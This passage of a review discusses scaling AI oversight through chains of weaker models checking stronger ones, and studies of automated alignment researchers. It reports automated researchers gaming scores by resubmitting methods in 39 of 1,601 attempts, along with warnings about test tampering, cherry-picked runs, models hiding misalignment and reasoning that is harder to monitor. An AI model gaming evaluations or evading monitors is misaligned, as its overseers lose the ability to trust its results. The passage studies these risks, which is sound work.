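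The tools for checking a successor can also get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

The induction also needs every step to succeed. A chain of 20 steps has an 82% chance of working if each step has a 99% chance, but only a 12% chance if each has a 90% chance. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. Engels and colleagues model this tradeoff. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point Elo advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general capability, and that skill in the game rises one point for each point of general capability.

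| Total gap in general capability | Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 400 | 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 400 | 4 | 85% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 50% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 76% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 85% | 4% |

For the larger gap, no number of steps does better than about 6%. But this result assumes that the overseer's advantage stays at 400 points and that the overseer gets only one attempt at each step. The chances could be much better if developers can catch a failure and try again, or if each generation of AI improves the methods of oversight. People who accept the induction are in effect counting on oversight to improve as fast as the systems it checks.

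Burns and colleagues ran a small test of the same idea by training their largest model through a chain of intermediate ones. This clearly helped with chess puzzles, but in early tests it helped only a little with language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

### Automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which the company had AI systems work on an alignment problem, training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven. But calculating that score requires the correct answers, which nobody will have for tasks that only a superhuman system can do.

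In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) gave AI systems ten known problems to fix, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, reward hacking, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, and tried it on an open model with about 2 to 7 billion weights. It then got a score based on three to five tests of the problem and tried again. The copies could not train on the test questions or on a stronger model's output.

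For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the researchers had kept from the AI systems. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases they reduced the problem in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the AI systems optimised for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

Anthropic reports that the best automated method for deception closed 85% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison favours the AI systems because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct.

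The study provides less evidence about capability gains than it may seem to. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but a method that raised those scores would have passed. This check shows that the fixes did little damage to these abilities, but it was not designed to detect improvements. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, made stronger claims. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

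One part of the study comes close to a single step of the induction. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

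This was an easy version of the step. The two models were very close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one general index, and the unfinished model had already had some training on alignment. Sonnet 5 started with ten known problems to fix and optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. No one tested whether the improvement would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning. The result shows that a slightly weaker AI can fix known problems in a stronger one when a test can detect them, but it doesn't cover models that hide their misalignment from the test.

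A monitor also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI that pursued high scores more aggressively could tamper with the tests or choose only its best runs.

They also expect this kind of research to get slower. Each training run in the study took about half an hour, so the AI systems could try hundreds of ideas. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and a researcher may need many such runs to see one. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.
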